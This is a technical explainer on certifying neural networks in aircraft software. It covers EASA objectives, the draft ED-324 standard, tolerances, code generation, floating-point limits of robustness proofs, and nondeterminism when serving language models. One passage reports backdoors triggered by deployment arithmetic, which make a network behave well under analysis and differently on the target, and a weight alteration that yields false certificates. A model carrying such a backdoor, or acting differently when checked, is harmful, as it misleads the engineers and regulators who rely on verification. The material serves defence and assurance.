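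| Picture | Sign present? | Trained model's score | Inference model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 2 | yes | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 3 | yes | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 4 | no | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Each model is right about three of the four pictures, so their performance is the same. But the trained model misses the sign in picture 3, and the inference model misses the one in picture 2. Their decisions differ on half the pictures, two scores differ by more than the tolerance, and none of the scores match exactly. Comparing only the models' accuracy would not reveal these differences.

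The list runs roughly from the strongest claim to the weakest, but keeping scores within a tolerance does not guarantee the same decisions. If a score falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the change is within the tolerance, but the aircraft no longer brakes. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 exceeds the tolerance without changing the decision, though it would still matter if another program averaged the scores of several pictures before braking.

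Engineers also have to say which inputs a claim covers. If the trained and deployed models produce bit-identical outputs on 10,000 test images, the claim that they match holds for those images. Extending it to every possible image requires an argument about how the programs work, for example that both do the same additions in the same order.

### What EASA asks for

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper lets the applicant decide how closely the deployed model must match the trained model, and it does not require any one of these claims. It sets out a sequence of objectives, most of them labelled IMP for implementation.

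The sequence starts on the learning side of the W. Under LM-06, the applicant documents any post-training optimization that may change the model's behaviour and assesses its effect. EASA gives quantization and pruning (removing weights that contribute little) as examples. If engineers quantize the digit network at this stage, the 8-bit version has to pass the learning-side tests, and later comparisons use that version as the baseline. LM-15 then requires a description of the resulting model, and IMP-02 requires the applicant to validate that description.

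Before converting the model, the applicant writes the requirements for the implementation under IMP-01. These include the tolerances for comparing the trained and deployed models, the expected performance on the test set, the preparation of the input, the memory, and the worst-case execution time (the longest the program can take to produce an answer). Setting the tolerances first makes it harder to choose them to fit the differences found later. Issue 02 does not specify how large a tolerance may be.

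IMP-04 requires the applicant to identify every conversion and optimization step, validate its effect on the model and name the tools used. Only optimizations that leave behaviour and performance unaffected belong on the implementation side of the W-shaped process. EASA's examples are the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, and Winograd's convolution routines, though both can change the output, and 8-bit quantization is itself a choice of arithmetic. The tolerance seems to decide whether a step qualifies, because EASA says applicants should take it into account when they confirm that the step has no impact. A loose tolerance could therefore let an applicant treat quantization as an implementation detail and avoid LM-06, so an authority has good reason to examine the tolerance early.

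Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the model properties that should be preserved and verifies that no transformation has degraded them. EASA expects this to need specific methods such as formal proof, though a proof about a network may not hold for its deployed code. Under IMP-07, the applicant analyses the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the inference model, including differences in their mathematical libraries. IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target hardware.

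The applicant then tests the inference model's performance (IMP-08), its stability when inputs fluctuate (IMP-09) and its robustness in adverse conditions (IMP-10). These objectives largely repeat the tests of the trained model, but the tests suggested under IMP-10 omit the adversarial cases (inputs constructed to mislead the model) that EASA suggests for the trained model. Many adversarial inputs lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change in the scores is most likely to change the answer. An applicant who wants to skip the platform analysis should probably rerun the adversarial cases on the target platform.

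IMP-11 adds tests against the requirements, both on the target platform and in the surrounding subsystem with representative connections to the sensors. A mistake in preparing the camera image could easily show up only in the subsystem tests.

If a bought model arrives already in its deployed form, Issue 02 exempts the buyer from the objectives for testing the trained model and from those for planning and carrying out the conversion (IMP-01 to IMP-05). IMP-06 to IMP-11 still apply. However, IMP-06 refers to tolerances that nobody has set and to a trained model that the buyer may never have seen, so most of the evidence has to come from direct tests of the inference model.

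The proposed Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, to the scope, according to EASA's announcement. The announcement mentions no change to the implementation objectives, but an applicant would still need to check the final wording before relying on the numbers used here.

### What the draft industry standard adds

The draft of ED-324 puts a document between the two halves of the W. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes this document as a permanent record of the model that leaves out everything needed only for training, such as the loss function. The document specifies the model as a graph, defines each operation unambiguously and gives the rules for combining the operations. Programmers work from it much as they would from any other software specification.

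The inference model must then preserve the description's semantics, meaning what the described computation does. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) calls this the standard's main objective for implementation. According to Valot and colleagues, this could mean matching the output numbers or only the resulting classification, and the objectives are deliberately broad enough to allow for each company's own process.

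SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, suggests that performance matters most. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also equates safety in machine learning with meeting stated performance thresholds. On that view, a model that is wrong on 4 per cent of inputs can be correct if the requirement allows 5 per cent.

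The slides also define the unit under assurance, a "machine learning constituent", as one or more models together with the data processing they need. The developer treats it as a single entity, though it may contain several hardware and software items or form part of one item. This wide boundary is useful because two items can each be correct and still not work together.

Suppose one team writes the program that shrinks the camera image and another implements the network. The first team is required to "halve the image by linear interpolation", and its program does so, but it samples the image at different points than the training pipeline does. The second team copies every weight and operation correctly. Both items meet their requirements and pass their reviews, yet the network receives images shifted by half a pixel relative to those it was trained on. The fault appears only when someone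 runs a raw image through the whole constituent and compares the result with the training pipeline's.

All this could still change, because EUROCAE's work list still shows ED-324 as a draft and SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to the slides.

### How much the description has to fix

A mathematically unambiguous description can still allow many different outputs. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail, each including everything in the one before. The last column applies their levels to examples from earlier sections.

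| Level | What the description fixes | A change it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical function | Replacing the digit network's three linear layers with one |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is too large for them | Adding the 576 products in another order |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential | Using an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding |
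| SL3 | The hardware unit and storage for each operation, and the rounding rule | None that changes an output bit |

At SL3, even where the compiler stores intermediate results matters. Some processors keep more digits in their registers (the small stores next to the arithmetic units) than they write to memory. If the compiler runs out of registers and moves an intermediate result to memory, the result is rounded. A C programmer can force this every time by marking the variable "volatile".

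If the deployed model matched the trained model bit for bit, the rest of the argument would be easy. To achieve this, the developer would have to work out exactly what the training framework's code does and reproduce it. Valot and colleagues consider this a very large effort, and the work would apply to only one version of a framework that changes regularly.

It may be easier to compare two builds of the aircraft's C program. Engineers could compile it for a workstation as well, with settings that forbid combined multiply-add instructions and fix which mathematical routines are used. The two builds are much more likely to match bit for bit than PyTorch and an avionics computer are. The engineers could then run most of the tests on the workstation and a smaller set on the aircraft's processor to check that the bits agree. They would still have to compare the C program with the trained model,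 but within a tolerance.

Real models are too large to describe by hand, so Valot and colleagues expect developers to generate the description with an exporter. They choose ONNX because many tools support it. If the exporter leaves out a branch of the program, the description will be precise but wrong. Programmers could then implement it perfectly, and comparing the description with the implementation on the aircraft would not reveal the error. The comparison therefore has to start from the trained model in its framework.

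ONNX was not designed as a specification for certified software. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* extends another exchange format, NNEF, with formal definitions, and mentions a working group formed to propose an ONNX profile for aeronautics. A profile is a restricted version of a standard with tighter rules. To be useful here, the aeronautics profile would have to settle questions that caused trouble in conversion, such as where to sample when resizing an image, how to round ties, and which position to return when the largest value appears more than once. If it fixed only the mathematics, it would reach SL0, and two correct implementations could still give different answers.

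### From a tolerance to a performance guarantee

Valot and colleagues propose a way to choose the tolerance from the performance requirement. Call the correct answer *f*, the trained model's answer *f*₁ and the inference model's answer *f*₂. For any input,

|*f* − *f*₂| ≤ |*f* − *f*₁| + |*f*₁ − *f*₂|

The inference model's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models. Suppose an altitude recommendation may be wrong by at most 500 feet on any test case, and the trained model's worst error is 460 feet. If the two models never differ by more than 40 feet on the test cases, the inference model also meets the requirement. If the trained model's worst error were exactly 500 feet, the tolerance for differences between the models would be zero, and only an exact copy would be sure to meet the requirement.

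The designers therefore have to make the trained model do better than the requirement, by a margin large enough to allow for any performance lost in conversion. A more detailed description of the trained model reduces this margin, because the deployed model differs less from the trained one, but it takes more work to implement.

The margin depends on how the requirement measures error. For the mean absolute error, it equals the tolerance *ε*. For the mean squared error, Valot and colleagues give a margin of *ε*² + 2*ε* × bias, where the bias is the average error with its sign. This margin appears too small in general. For example, if the trained model's answers in two test cases are 1 too high and 1 too low, the bias is zero and the mean squared error is 1. If conversion moves each answer another 0.1 away from the truth, the mean squared error rises by 0.21 to 1.21, but the formula gives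 a margin of only 0.01. Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error gives a margin of 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, which equals the rise.

For a classifier, the method uses the scores from which the model picks its answer. Suppose the trained digit network is right on 9,700 of 10,000 test images, and no score changes by more than 0.05 in the inference model. An answer can change only if the best two scores were within 0.1 of each other. If 40 of the correct answers were that close, the inference model must still be right on at least 9,660 images, or 96.6 per cent. Engineers can use the same check to find which images to inspect.

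The formal definition behind this method is weaker than the method itself. Valot and colleagues say an inference model preserves the semantics if it implements the description and still meets every performance limit on the test data. If the sign detector had to be 75 per cent accurate, the inference model in the four-picture example would meet the second condition even though it changed two decisions. An applicant who needs the decisions to stay the same has to add that as a requirement.

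In industrial case studies, Valot and colleagues found that converted models could satisfy the same properties as the trained ones, even at reduced precision or on an embedded platform. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to the properties and data they tested.

### Code that people can trace to the model

The simplest way to make such claims checkable is to generate simple code. ACETONE, developed at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA with partners including Airbus, generates C code for each layer of a trained network from the network's description. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) say in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* that the code performs the operations in the description and that its outputs match the training framework's to within numerical error, which in the terms used above is a claim about outputs within a tolerance.

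The structure also helps a reviewer, who could take one convolution from the digit network's description, find the corresponding loops in the C code, and check the weights, loop limits and edge handling. An optimizing compiler that merges several layers and rearranges the arithmetic removes this correspondence. ACETONE's code is also regular enough for the analysis tool OTAWA to estimate its worst-case execution time.

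ACETONE's developers designed the code to be easy to certify, which does not mean that an authority has approved it. It handles only networks in which data flow forward from input to output, such as convolutional ones, and the board's memory limits their size. The original version also ran everything on one processor core, which is slow.

The 2026 version spreads the layers over several cores and fixes before flight which core runs each layer and when. Calculating a layer on two cores is sometimes quicker than sending its result from one to the other. Suppose layer A takes 1 millisecond, and layers B and C both need its result and take 3 milliseconds each. One core needs 7 milliseconds for all three. If a second core runs C but waits another millisecond for A's result to arrive, the work takes 5 milliseconds. If the second core calculates A itself, the work takes 4.

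Aït-Aïssa and colleagues leave the code for each layer unchanged, so moving a layer to another core should not alter its rounding. Many networks are a plain sequence of layers, with nothing to run in parallel, so the user may have to split some layers into separate branches before giving the model to ACETONE. If a split divides a long sum into two shorter ones, the rounding will change, and under Issue 02 the applicant would presumably have to validate the split as a transformation.

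### Why graphics processors remain a problem

An ordinary processor limits the size of the network, and the obvious alternative is a GPU. EASA expects its existing guidance to cover programmable logic chips, custom chips and other commercial hardware, and it has separate guidance for multicore processors. It says GPUs and other AI accelerators will need their own guidance because they can have very complex interference mechanisms and non-deterministic pipelines.

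Interference occurs when several calculations compete for the same memory or connection and delay one another. A pipeline overlaps the stages of many instructions, and if the overlap varies between runs, so does the running time. An applicant can measure a thousand runs and still not know the longest possible time. Calculating that time instead is hard because the maker keeps information about the chip secret. Variable scheduling can also change the order of additions, which can change the output.

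Ordinary multicore processors pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues add a safety margin to every execution time instead of analysing how their cores delay one another when using the shared memory. A developer would have to justify the size of that margin. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues also judge that aviation, which is still moving from single-core to multicore processors, is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

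ED-324 may not fill the gap. According to the 2025 slides, the draft treats supporting hardware, including graphics processors, as "random hardware", so the safety analysis presumably counts hardware failures as chance events with a certain rate. That would suit a broken memory cell, but it would not cover a GPU that adds numbers in a different order from one run to the next, because that GPU has not failed.

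Developers who want to use a runtime that an independent assessor has approved for road vehicles would have to check what the certificate covers. It may cover only one software version on one chip, with a limited set of operations and number formats. They would especially need to check whether it includes the compiler that prepares the model or only the program that executes it, because a runtime that works correctly will still execute a model that the compiler has damaged. No such certificate can cover the conversion of a model created after the certificate was signed. An aviation authority would also have to agree that evidence gathered under an automotive standard meets its own objectives.

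### Testing on the target or qualifying the converter

If nobody verified its output, a converter would need the same qualification levels as a training framework, TQL-3 for level C software and TQL-4 for level D. Qualifying the converter is attractive because it addresses the translation rules themselves. A reviewed and tested rule should work on untried images, whereas a test on the target covers only the images used.

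But qualifying the converter would not cover the runtime, the compiler that runs after it or the processor. The converter's maker would have to write requirements for all its features and keep the evidence up to date, which is plausible for a small generator like ACETONE but much less so for a large optimizing compiler. Qualification would also do little to reduce the applicant's work under Issue 02, because IMP-08 to IMP-10 require tests of the inference model anyway. It could reduce the work more under ED-324, because Valot and colleagues read the draft as saying that developers need not repeat the design-phase tests on the target once the semantics are preserved.

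Tests on the target are stronger if engineers directly compare the outputs of the trained and deployed models as well as measuring accuracy. Ten extra failures would be hard to notice among an expected 500 from accuracy alone, but a direct comparison would show those ten images as disagreements between the models. Rounding will cause a few other disagreements, but engineers can check whether the top two scores were nearly tied in each case.

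A direct comparison also needs no labels, because the trained model supplies the reference answers, so engineers can use ordinary camera recordings from any number of flights. At six pictures a second, the target hardware could process a million pictures in about two days. If the pictures were independent and the two models' decisions agreed on every one, the rate of disagreement would be below about three in a million with 95 per cent confidence. To come close to this bound in practice, engineers would have to draw the pictures from many flights and deliberately include rare conditions.

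The comparison cannot show that the trained model is correct, and it would miss a fault that the trained and deployed models share, so the labelled tests remain necessary. It is also unlikely to catch a fault that appears only in conditions absent from the recordings. For levels C and D, the best combination is probably a simple, readable, unqualified code generator, a full set of labelled tests on the target and a much larger comparison without labels. Qualifying the generator makes more sense for a company that expects to release many models with the same version.

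Bezzecchi and colleagues note that any change to the inference platform or development environment requires an impact analysis, and that earlier certification does not carry over automatically. For example, a new compiler version may change the order of operations even if the weights and the C code stay the same. If engineers had kept the unlabelled pictures and the old outputs, they could repeat the comparison in two days and see which decisions had changed.

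## Do mathematical proofs about a network hold for its deployed code?

Tests cover only the inputs that engineers try, but a neural network verifier, which is a program, tries to prove a statement about every input in some region. EASA's objective IMP-06, on preserving a model's properties through conversion, allows for formal proof. An applicant may therefore want to prove something about the trained model and rely on that proof for the version deployed in the aircraft.

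### What a verifier proves

The most common property is local robustness. Take an input *x* and a distance *ε*. The network is robust at *x* if

class(*x*′) = class(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

The size of the region depends on the distance measure. If the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, *ε* = 0.1 lets every pixel change at once by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so the same *ε* allows far less total change.

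A network's answer can be robust but wrong. For example, if the digit network reads a certain 7 as a 1, a verifier may prove that it also reads every nearby image as a 1. Many realistic changes also fall outside the region the proof covers, since moving a striped image sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, therefore treats robustness as only part of showing that a system performs its intended function.

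A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how a proof works. Let *m* be the margin, the score of the current class minus the score of its rival:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

*m* = 0.15 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

At *x* = 0.5 the margin *m* is 0.15. With *ε* = 0.1, *x* can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A quick method bounds each hidden unit separately. Neither unit can exceed 0.1, so *m* is at least −0.05. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't show whether *m* stays positive. A verifier that can return an inconclusive result like this is called incomplete.

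A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases. If *x* is at least 0.5, then *h*₂ is zero and *m* = 0.65 − *x*, which is at least 0.05. If *x* is at most 0.5, then *h*₁ is zero and *m* = *x* − 0.35, which is also at least 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at this input.

Each hidden unit of this kind, called a ReLU, can double the number of cases, so a hundred of them could give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Good verifiers rule out most cases without checking them, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

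### Robust on paper, wrong in the program

The proof above used exact arithmetic, as most verifiers do when they model a network, but the deployed program rounds its results. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10 are about 0.00000095 apart. If a proof guarantees a margin of only 0.0000003 between two scores of about 10, the program may therefore compute a tie or put the scores in the wrong order.

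Rounding can also remove a property that a function has in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, a function that some networks apply between layers, divides *x* by |*x*| + 1 and never decreases in exact arithmetic as *x* grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the 32-bit result falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 as *x* rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

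Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point errors can defeat a robustness proof. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They ran each network with five PyTorch convolution routines, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. With 32 images from each data set, this gave 320 combinations of image and routine. In 82 of them, they found an image that the running network put in a different class, even though the image was inside the region verified as safe.

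All five routines failed at least once. The Winograd routine failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four together failed in 50 of 256. These rates do not apply to ordinary pictures, because Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the adjusted ones, so it was conservative enough to avoid false proofs here. It also gave a wrong answer when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves.

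Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same pattern with a verifier whose own code had been formally verified. For three normally trained networks, false claims existed only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search over ordinary test images found none at the distances people normally use. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger while the function in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same. The altered digit network was 98.33 per cent accurate, against 98.40 per cent before, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, nearly 8 per cent of the total.

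An attacker can also make the deployment environment the trigger. According to Murray, Szász and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that respond to the order of addition or the precision of the arithmetic. A network with such a backdoor can behave properly on the workstation where engineers analyse it and differently on the aircraft's processor. Tests on the target hardware would expose the backdoor if it changed the network's behaviour on ordinary images, but a proof about the workstation's arithmetic would not.

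For an honest developer, then, the gap matters mostly for claims with tiny margins. It matters much more if the model comes from a supplier the developer does not trust, because neither high accuracy nor a valid proof in exact arithmetic offers protection.

### Leaving room for rounding

A sound method has to calculate how large a margin is needed to cover rounding error. Jia and Rinard reject simply proving slightly more than necessary, such as proving robustness at 0.1 to claim it at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the extra distance is large enough.

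Murray starts from a simple test. Suppose the margin can never change by more than *L* times the distance moved. The input is then robust if

*m*(*x*) > *L* · *ε*

The weights give a value for *L*. In the two-unit network, each of the two layers can stretch a distance by at most √2, so *L* is 2 and the test proves robustness for any *ε* below 0.075. The true limit is 0.15, twice the limit obtained with this value of *L*.

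The deployed program has no such *L*, because rounding can make its output jump however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps *L* for the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance *E*:

*m*(*x*) − *L* · *ε* − *E* > 0

Here *E* covers the rounding error at *x* and every other input within *ε* of it. For the two-unit network with *ε* = 0.05, the proof would hold if *E* was below 0.05. The method must also show that no intermediate number becomes too large for its format.

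Allowing for rounding error reduces the number of certificates. The last column of the table comes from a version that runs the network once more in 64-bit precision and measures part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

| Task | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit execution | With the extra measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
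| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

An older verifier, ERAN, also allows for floating-point rounding. Its 32-bit analysis proved that answers were both correct and robust for 0.02 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, while Murray's method did so for 17 per cent, or 27.5 per cent with the extra measurement. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication, and these allowances accumulate through the layers.

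Neither tool certified anything at 16 bits. The bound on a sum's rounding error grows with the number of terms and becomes useless when that number times the relative rounding error reaches 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, for which this product is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.5 in 16-bit arithmetic. Real errors usually partly cancel, so a 16-bit network may work well even though this kind of analysis cannot prove it.

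Measured error limits are tighter than theoretical ones. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that checks another machine's results using both theoretical rounding bounds for each operation and error thresholds measured in practice. Measured thresholds help detect wrong results, but a proof that relied on them would hold only as far as the measurements were representative.

Rounding bounds also depend on how the processor does arithmetic. Murray's theory assumes that the processor rounds every operation to the nearest representable number, and it does not yet cover fused operations, hardware-specific routines or reduced-precision accelerators. Even TensorFlow's ordinary 32-bit routines replace extremely small results with zero, which the main version of the theory does not allow for, though an extension does.

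### Proving things about the quantized network

If the aircraft runs an 8-bit network, engineers can verify that network directly instead of the trained model. Barring overflow, the proof no longer depends on how a library groups its additions. Mistry, Saha and Biswas take this approach in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, for processors that have only integer arithmetic. They translate the network's exact bit-level behaviour into linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, and pass them to a solver.

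Rounding makes the solver's work harder in practice. A ReLU has two cases, but rounding its output to a signed 8-bit number produces a step function with up to 128 values. In theory, however, the problem is no harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that verifying a network already stored in a fixed number format is NP-complete, as it is in exact arithmetic. An earlier study had suggested that quantization made the problem much harder, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to that study's language for specifying properties, which could refer to individual bits.

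The verifier must also round ties as the runtime does, because in the earlier example of 2.5 steps the rounding rule decided the class.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get exact results even from floating-point hardware. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every activation is a multiple of another, every correct sum of their products is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. If that multiple is 0.01 and the hardware's error never exceeds 0.004, a computed sum of 2.373 must represent 2.37, and the program can round it to that value. This works only if the developers can bound the hardware's error and the network still performs well with such coarse values.

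Engineers who already have a proof about the trained model may prefer to extend it. If the margin is at least *γ* throughout the region and conversion changes no score there by more than *δ*, the decision is safe when

*γ* > 2*δ*

because one score can fall while the other rises. The two-unit network has *γ* = 0.05 at *ε* = 0.1, so *δ* would have to be below 0.025. A tolerance that engineers have checked only on test images is not enough, since *δ* must hold for every input in the region.

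Differential verification calculates such a bound for a network and its quantized or pruned version. The methods Murray reviews assume that both versions run in exact arithmetic, so they account for how quantization changes the function but not for rounding in the deployed program. A complete argument also needs a bound on the rounding error.

### From the graph to the machine code

A verifier that works on the deployed source code would avoid most of these assumptions, because C code specifies the number formats and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdicts in advance because they had either built the examples to have them or tried every input. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases,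 a wrong one in 3 per cent and none in the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

Another option is to check each compilation separately. After the compiler processes a model, a second program tries to prove that the output computes the same function as the input. The compiler can have bugs, as long as none affected this model. For instance, simple algebra is enough to check that an optimizer correctly folded batch normalization into a convolution. TrainVerify applies a similar check to plans that divide training among GPUs.

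However, the algebra is again exact. Folding changes the rounding, so a checker that required identical bits would reject the optimization, and one that allowed a difference would need a bound on the rounding error. Bit-level checking is also still limited to very small examples. Manino and colleagues cite work in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix-multiplication programs equivalent once the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

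A verified compiler has one proof that covers every program it compiles. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that its machine code behaves as the C source prescribes, including the order of floating-point operations. CompCert would suit the plain C code that a generator such as ACETONE writes. The proof begins at the C source, so it would not rule out a wrong weight or a badly translated layer in that source. CompCert also optimizes less aggressively than ordinary compilers and does not produce code for GPUs.

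The size of network that these methods can handle falls sharply as the proof gets closer to the deployed code:

| What the proof covers | Size reached in 2025 and 2026 work |
|---|---|
| Robustness in exact arithmetic | Over a million neurons, and networks with billions of parameters for methods based on *L* |
| Robustness under standard 32-bit rounding | Dense networks of about four million weights |
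| Properties of the C code | Single layers |

The middle figure follows from the layer sizes of Murray's widest network. But Murray's certifier could not yet process the digit network, which has only 81,194 weights, because it does not support convolutions. The runway-scale detector in the EASA and Daedalean estimate has about 100 million weights, far more than anything in the last two rows.

### Qualifying the verifier

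If the developer claims credit only for the robustness analysis, the verifier falls under criterion 3 of DO-178C and needs only TQL-5. If the developer also uses the proof to justify cancelling robustness tests, the verifier falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 at levels A and B. Cancelling tests on the target hardware would be risky, because those tests run the real arithmetic, which the proof may have left out.

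The tool operational requirements are a good place to deal with this. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which inference implementations a verifier's results cover. A user could turn that statement into requirements on the number format, rounding rule, convolution routine and treatment of very small numbers, then check that the aircraft's software meets them. If the proof assumes direct convolution but the runtime uses Winograd's method, the developer cannot claim credit for the proof.

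For the TQL-5 tests, the user needs networks with known answers. The two-unit network is robust up to a distance of 0.15, so a complete verifier should accept 0.14 and reject 0.16. In a harder test, Murray confirmed that the new certifier rejected every false certificate found earlier, including the 598 from the altered networks.

Widely used verifiers have had less of this kind of scrutiny than one might expect. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest among seven tools. A correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, but the organizers generally did not know the right answers. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply an input that caused it, and the organizers ran that input through the network. A false claim of robustness was therefore penalized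 only if another tool found a counterexample. According to Murray, five of the seven tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

A proof-producing verifier lets someone check a claim of robustness as well. It outputs a proof along with its verdict, and a much smaller program checks the proof. Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz describe the approach in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

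The two-unit network shows what the checker has to do. The proof assumes that the margin can be zero or less. When *x* is at least 0.5, the margin is 0.65 − *x*, so *x* would have to be at least 0.65. But *x* is at most 0.6, and adding the two inequalities gives 0.65 ≤ 0.6, which is false. The other case leads to a contradiction in the same way. For larger networks, Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. The verifier has to search for the cases and the multipliers for each sum. The checker only confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

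The developer can then qualify the checker instead of the verifier, since DO-330 lets one tool check another's output. This is particularly useful because several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, use Gurobi, a commercial solver for which users would have difficulty obtaining the development evidence that TQL-4 requires. With a qualified checker, they no longer need to trust Gurobi.

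The checker must still read the right network and the right property. If it loads the model with the same library as the verifier, both tools could misread a layer in the same way, and DO-330 does not allow such a shared error. The checker also accepts the proof's model of arithmetic, so it can correctly approve a proof that holds in exact arithmetic but not for the 32-bit program. A proof with millions of cases may take a long time to check, though the user can divide the cases among many computers.

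Murray's method needs no separate proof file, because the test for each image is a short calculation that takes a few milliseconds. The theory behind it has a machine-checked proof in the Rocq proof assistant, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray used generative AI to write both. Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so AI authorship is not a problem for the proof as long as people have read the definitions and assumptions carefully, which Murray did. The Python has no such check, so for now it would need qualification like any other verification tool.

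## Why does the same large model behave differently across serving systems?

The provider of a large language model runs many copies of it, processes several customers' requests together, and changes the software while people are using it. The system can therefore process two identical requests with different arithmetic, and occasionally with different code. An avionics network, by contrast, runs as one program on one known processor and follows the same steps for every image.

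### How a server answers a request

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities. The server picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the server always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

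The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces one token at a time (decoding). The server keeps the intermediate values for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If many prompts begin with the same instructions, the server can reuse the cached values for that part. It may also split a long prompt into chunks so that other users don't have to wait.

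Reading the weights from memory takes much of the time in decoding, and one read can serve many requests. The serving software, or engine, therefore batches the requests in progress and changes the batch as requests arrive and finish. The open-source engines vLLM and SGLang both do this.

A large model also has to be split across chips that exchange and add partial results, as BLOOM was during training. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company spreads its Claude models over tens of chips or more. It runs them on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and sells access through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic has to validate any infrastructure change on all of these platforms.

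The serving configuration includes all these choices, as well as the weights, number format, sampling settings and any text the software adds around the user's message.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of a model on the same question in which the answers diverge at a single token. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In the second, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" had 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have". After that the model was continuing two different texts, so the answers would have remained different even if the arithmetic had been identical from then on.

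How often this happens depends on how close the logits of the two most probable tokens are and how far rounding moves them. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, using three models of about 3 to 8 billion weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They expressed the gap between the two logits in nats, a logarithmic unit. A gap of 0.1 nats means that the most probable token is about 10 per cent more probable than the runner-up.

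The typical gap was large, with medians from 4 to 19 nats, but about 1 per cent of positions had a gap below 0.1. In bfloat16, the usual format, changing the type of GPU moved the gap by a median of 0.063 nats. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below *x* was roughly *ρx*, with *ρ* between 0.06 and 0.17. If every position had the same shift Δ, the chance that a token changes would be about

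*p* = ½ · *ρ* · Δ

because half the shifts widen the gap instead of closing it. The chance of at least one change in an answer of *L* tokens is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ

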